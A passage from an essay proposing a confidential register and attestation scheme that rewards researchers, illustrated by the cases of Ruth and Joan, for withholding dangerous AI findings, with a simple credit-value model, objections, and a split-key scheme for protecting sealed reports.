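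Finally, the scheme needs a rule to protect priority when someone else publishes the same finding. Suppose a university group publishes the same method eight months later. Ruth asks the register to open her team's entry. The committee confirms that the two methods match and that her report would not reveal anything dangerous that the university group left out. The company must then let her team publish within a month, with the original date and a note explaining the delay, as Breit's committee promised the physicists in 1940. The university group keeps its credit for publishing first, and later authors can cite both.

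Journals and conferences would have to agree to print Ruth's paper even though its main result was no longer new. If the university group also thought the method dangerous, it could make its own entry in the register, and both groups could claim an independent discovery later. The register would then show how often different people make the same secret discovery. Merton and his critics had to argue about this from lists of published cases.

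### What the scheme would be worth to a researcher

A simple model shows which parts of the scheme matter most. It is illustrative, and nobody has measured the numbers. Let C be the credit a researcher would get by publishing at once. Withholding the finding is then worth

C × [u + (1 − p)d + pf]

Here u is the share of the credit that the researcher receives immediately, from the register and the attestation, and p is the chance that someone else finds the result before its release. The researcher later receives a further share, which is d if nobody else finds it by then and f if somebody does.

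| Case | u | p | d | f | Value of withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.20C |
| Weak scheme | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.46C |
| Weak scheme with release after a year | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.61C |
| Strong scheme | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.84C |

In the weak scheme, a researcher who cared only about credit would lose 54% of it by withholding the finding. Raising u and f to 0.4 reduces the loss to 16%. Slightly more than half of the improvement comes from u, because the researcher gets that share whatever happens, while f matters only if someone else finds the result. Raising u alone would leave the researcher with 0.66C, and raising f alone would leave 0.64C.

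The third row shows the effect of time. If the average wait for rediscovery is four years, a chance of 0.6 means about three years and eight months of secrecy. Releasing the result after one year cuts the chance to 0.22, which is worth almost as much to the researcher as either of those improvements. A company can release early only if the danger has passed.

Withholding is worth less than publishing in every row, so someone who wants only credit would still do better to publish. A scheme like this therefore still relies on a researcher's concern for the public, on pay or on a contract, but it would reduce the loss that those motives have to outweigh. If Ruth valued the credit for her finding at $50,000, she would give up $27,000 by withholding it under the weak scheme and $8,000 under the strong one.

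The model leaves out when the credit arrives. This matters a great deal to Joan because she needs something to show within months, whereas Ruth can wait for later recognition. An intern might therefore reasonably prefer a scheme with a high u and no rule for rediscovery to one with a low u and such a rule.

It also shows a conflict between the researcher and the public. In the weak scheme, Ruth loses 0.4C, the difference between d and f, if someone rediscovers her finding, so she has a good reason to keep rivals off the subject. In the strong scheme she loses only 0.1C, and she might be tempted to say more about her finding in public because the extra recognition now would outweigh the risk of drawing in a competitor. If that competitor published, the public would bear the harm. The hazard committee should therefore decide what the public entry reveals, and a researcher who says more should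 lose the attestation.

### Objections to the scheme

A claim can reveal part of a secret even without its details, as Gidney argued after Google's announcement. Conjecture went further and considered it a leak to tell outsiders that the company was interested in a published technique for training models faster. Its staff were to avoid implying that they had any dangerous information. When a claim would reveal too much, the register could publish only a code. Ruth's team would lose most of the public recognition, but Joan could still show her attestation privately to a few employers, and the date of the finding would be on record.

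A company that seldom uses the register would reveal something by suddenly filing ten entries, even if each contained only a code. It could instead file one code a month, computed from a list of that month's codes, including in months when it had found nothing. Outsiders would not know how many findings the monthly code covered. When the company disclosed one finding, it would show the whole list, so readers could confirm that the finding's code was on it and count the findings that were still secret.

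Secrecy also makes exaggerations and honest mistakes, like the one Arnon's team made about its toxin, harder to notice. Reviewers who repeat the experiment would catch many such errors, but they could still be too generous, because nobody outside can compare their praise with the work. The register should therefore publish how often reviewers say that a conference would have accepted a finding, and check, after each finding is released, whether other scientists agree. The attestation should leave out anything the reviewers cannot examine, following the rule that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose for safety claims that nobody can check.

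A more serious worry is that rewards would encourage dangerous research. Partnership on AI lists perverse incentives among the risks of its own recommendations, which included praise for spotting harm. In the model, a harmless project that leads to a published paper earns C, so it still beats a dangerous project of the same difficulty. But people also choose projects by how long they take. Under the weak scheme, a dangerous project is the better choice only if it takes less than 46% as long as the harmless one, and under the strong scheme the threshold rises to 84%.

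Two rules would limit the temptation to pursue dangerous findings for credit. Reviewers should grade the science and give no extra credit for a more dangerous result. The register should also accept only findings from projects that passed a hazard review before they began or that unexpectedly turned out to be dangerous. Partnership on AI likewise recommends that managers look for possible harm earlier in a project. A researcher could still get around the second rule by describing a planned result as a surprise. A company that pays well for secret, dangerous work would create the same temptation without any register.

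Outsiders may also give attestations little weight. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites research by Charnock and colleagues, who argue that outside evaluators with only limited access to an AI model miss more problems, and that the people relying on their results trust them less. Hiring committees might react the same way to a finding they cannot see. If they gave Joan's attestation half the weight that the strong scheme assumes, u would fall from 0.4 to 0.2 and the value of withholding from 0.84C to 0.64C. That would still be better than the weak scheme, because the rule for rediscovery does not depend on the committee's trust.

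AI companies would probably accept attestations more readily than universities, because many of them keep secrets and could agree to recognise one another's. Academics' reactions may vary by field. In a survey of AI researchers reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), those who knew more about AI safety, or thought it more important, were more likely to support checking research for possible misuse before publication. This doesn't mean they would hire someone based on an attestation, but departments that work on AI safety look like the best place to start.

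Finally, the register would attract spies and criminals, who would want a list of dangerous discoveries and, as Gidney warned, of the people who understand them. It should keep authors' names inside the closed reports and confirm them only to employers the author has chosen.

It can protect the reports by never holding a key that opens them. Suppose the company encrypts a report with the key 1011 (a real key would be much longer). It picks a random number of the same length, say 0110, and gives that to the register. It combines the two with the ⊕ operation used in DES, which marks the places where they differ:

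1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101

It gives 1101 to a second organisation, perhaps a university in another country. Each number alone reveals nothing about the key, because the random number could have been anything. When the time comes to open the report, the two organisations combine their numbers:

1101 ⊕ 0110 = 1011

A thief would have to break into both organisations to read the report, and neither organisation could open it alone. But either could prevent its release by withholding or losing its number. Ruth's team could keep spare copies of the numbers with two other organisations.

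Vishwarupe and colleagues propose dividing confidential reviews by subject among several hosts, including government AI institutes, independent evaluators and secure university laboratories. Government institutes are used to handling secrets, but a government might want to keep a useful finding for itself, and an official could classify a report that the register was supposed to release. The institutes are therefore better suited to supplying reviewers than to holding the reports.

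Splitting the key does not stop reviewers from using what they learned. They will remember the method for years and may be working on related problems. If a reviewer later published something similar, the log of who saw what would help settle a dispute, but nobody could tell from it whether the reviewer had borrowed the idea or would have found it anyway.
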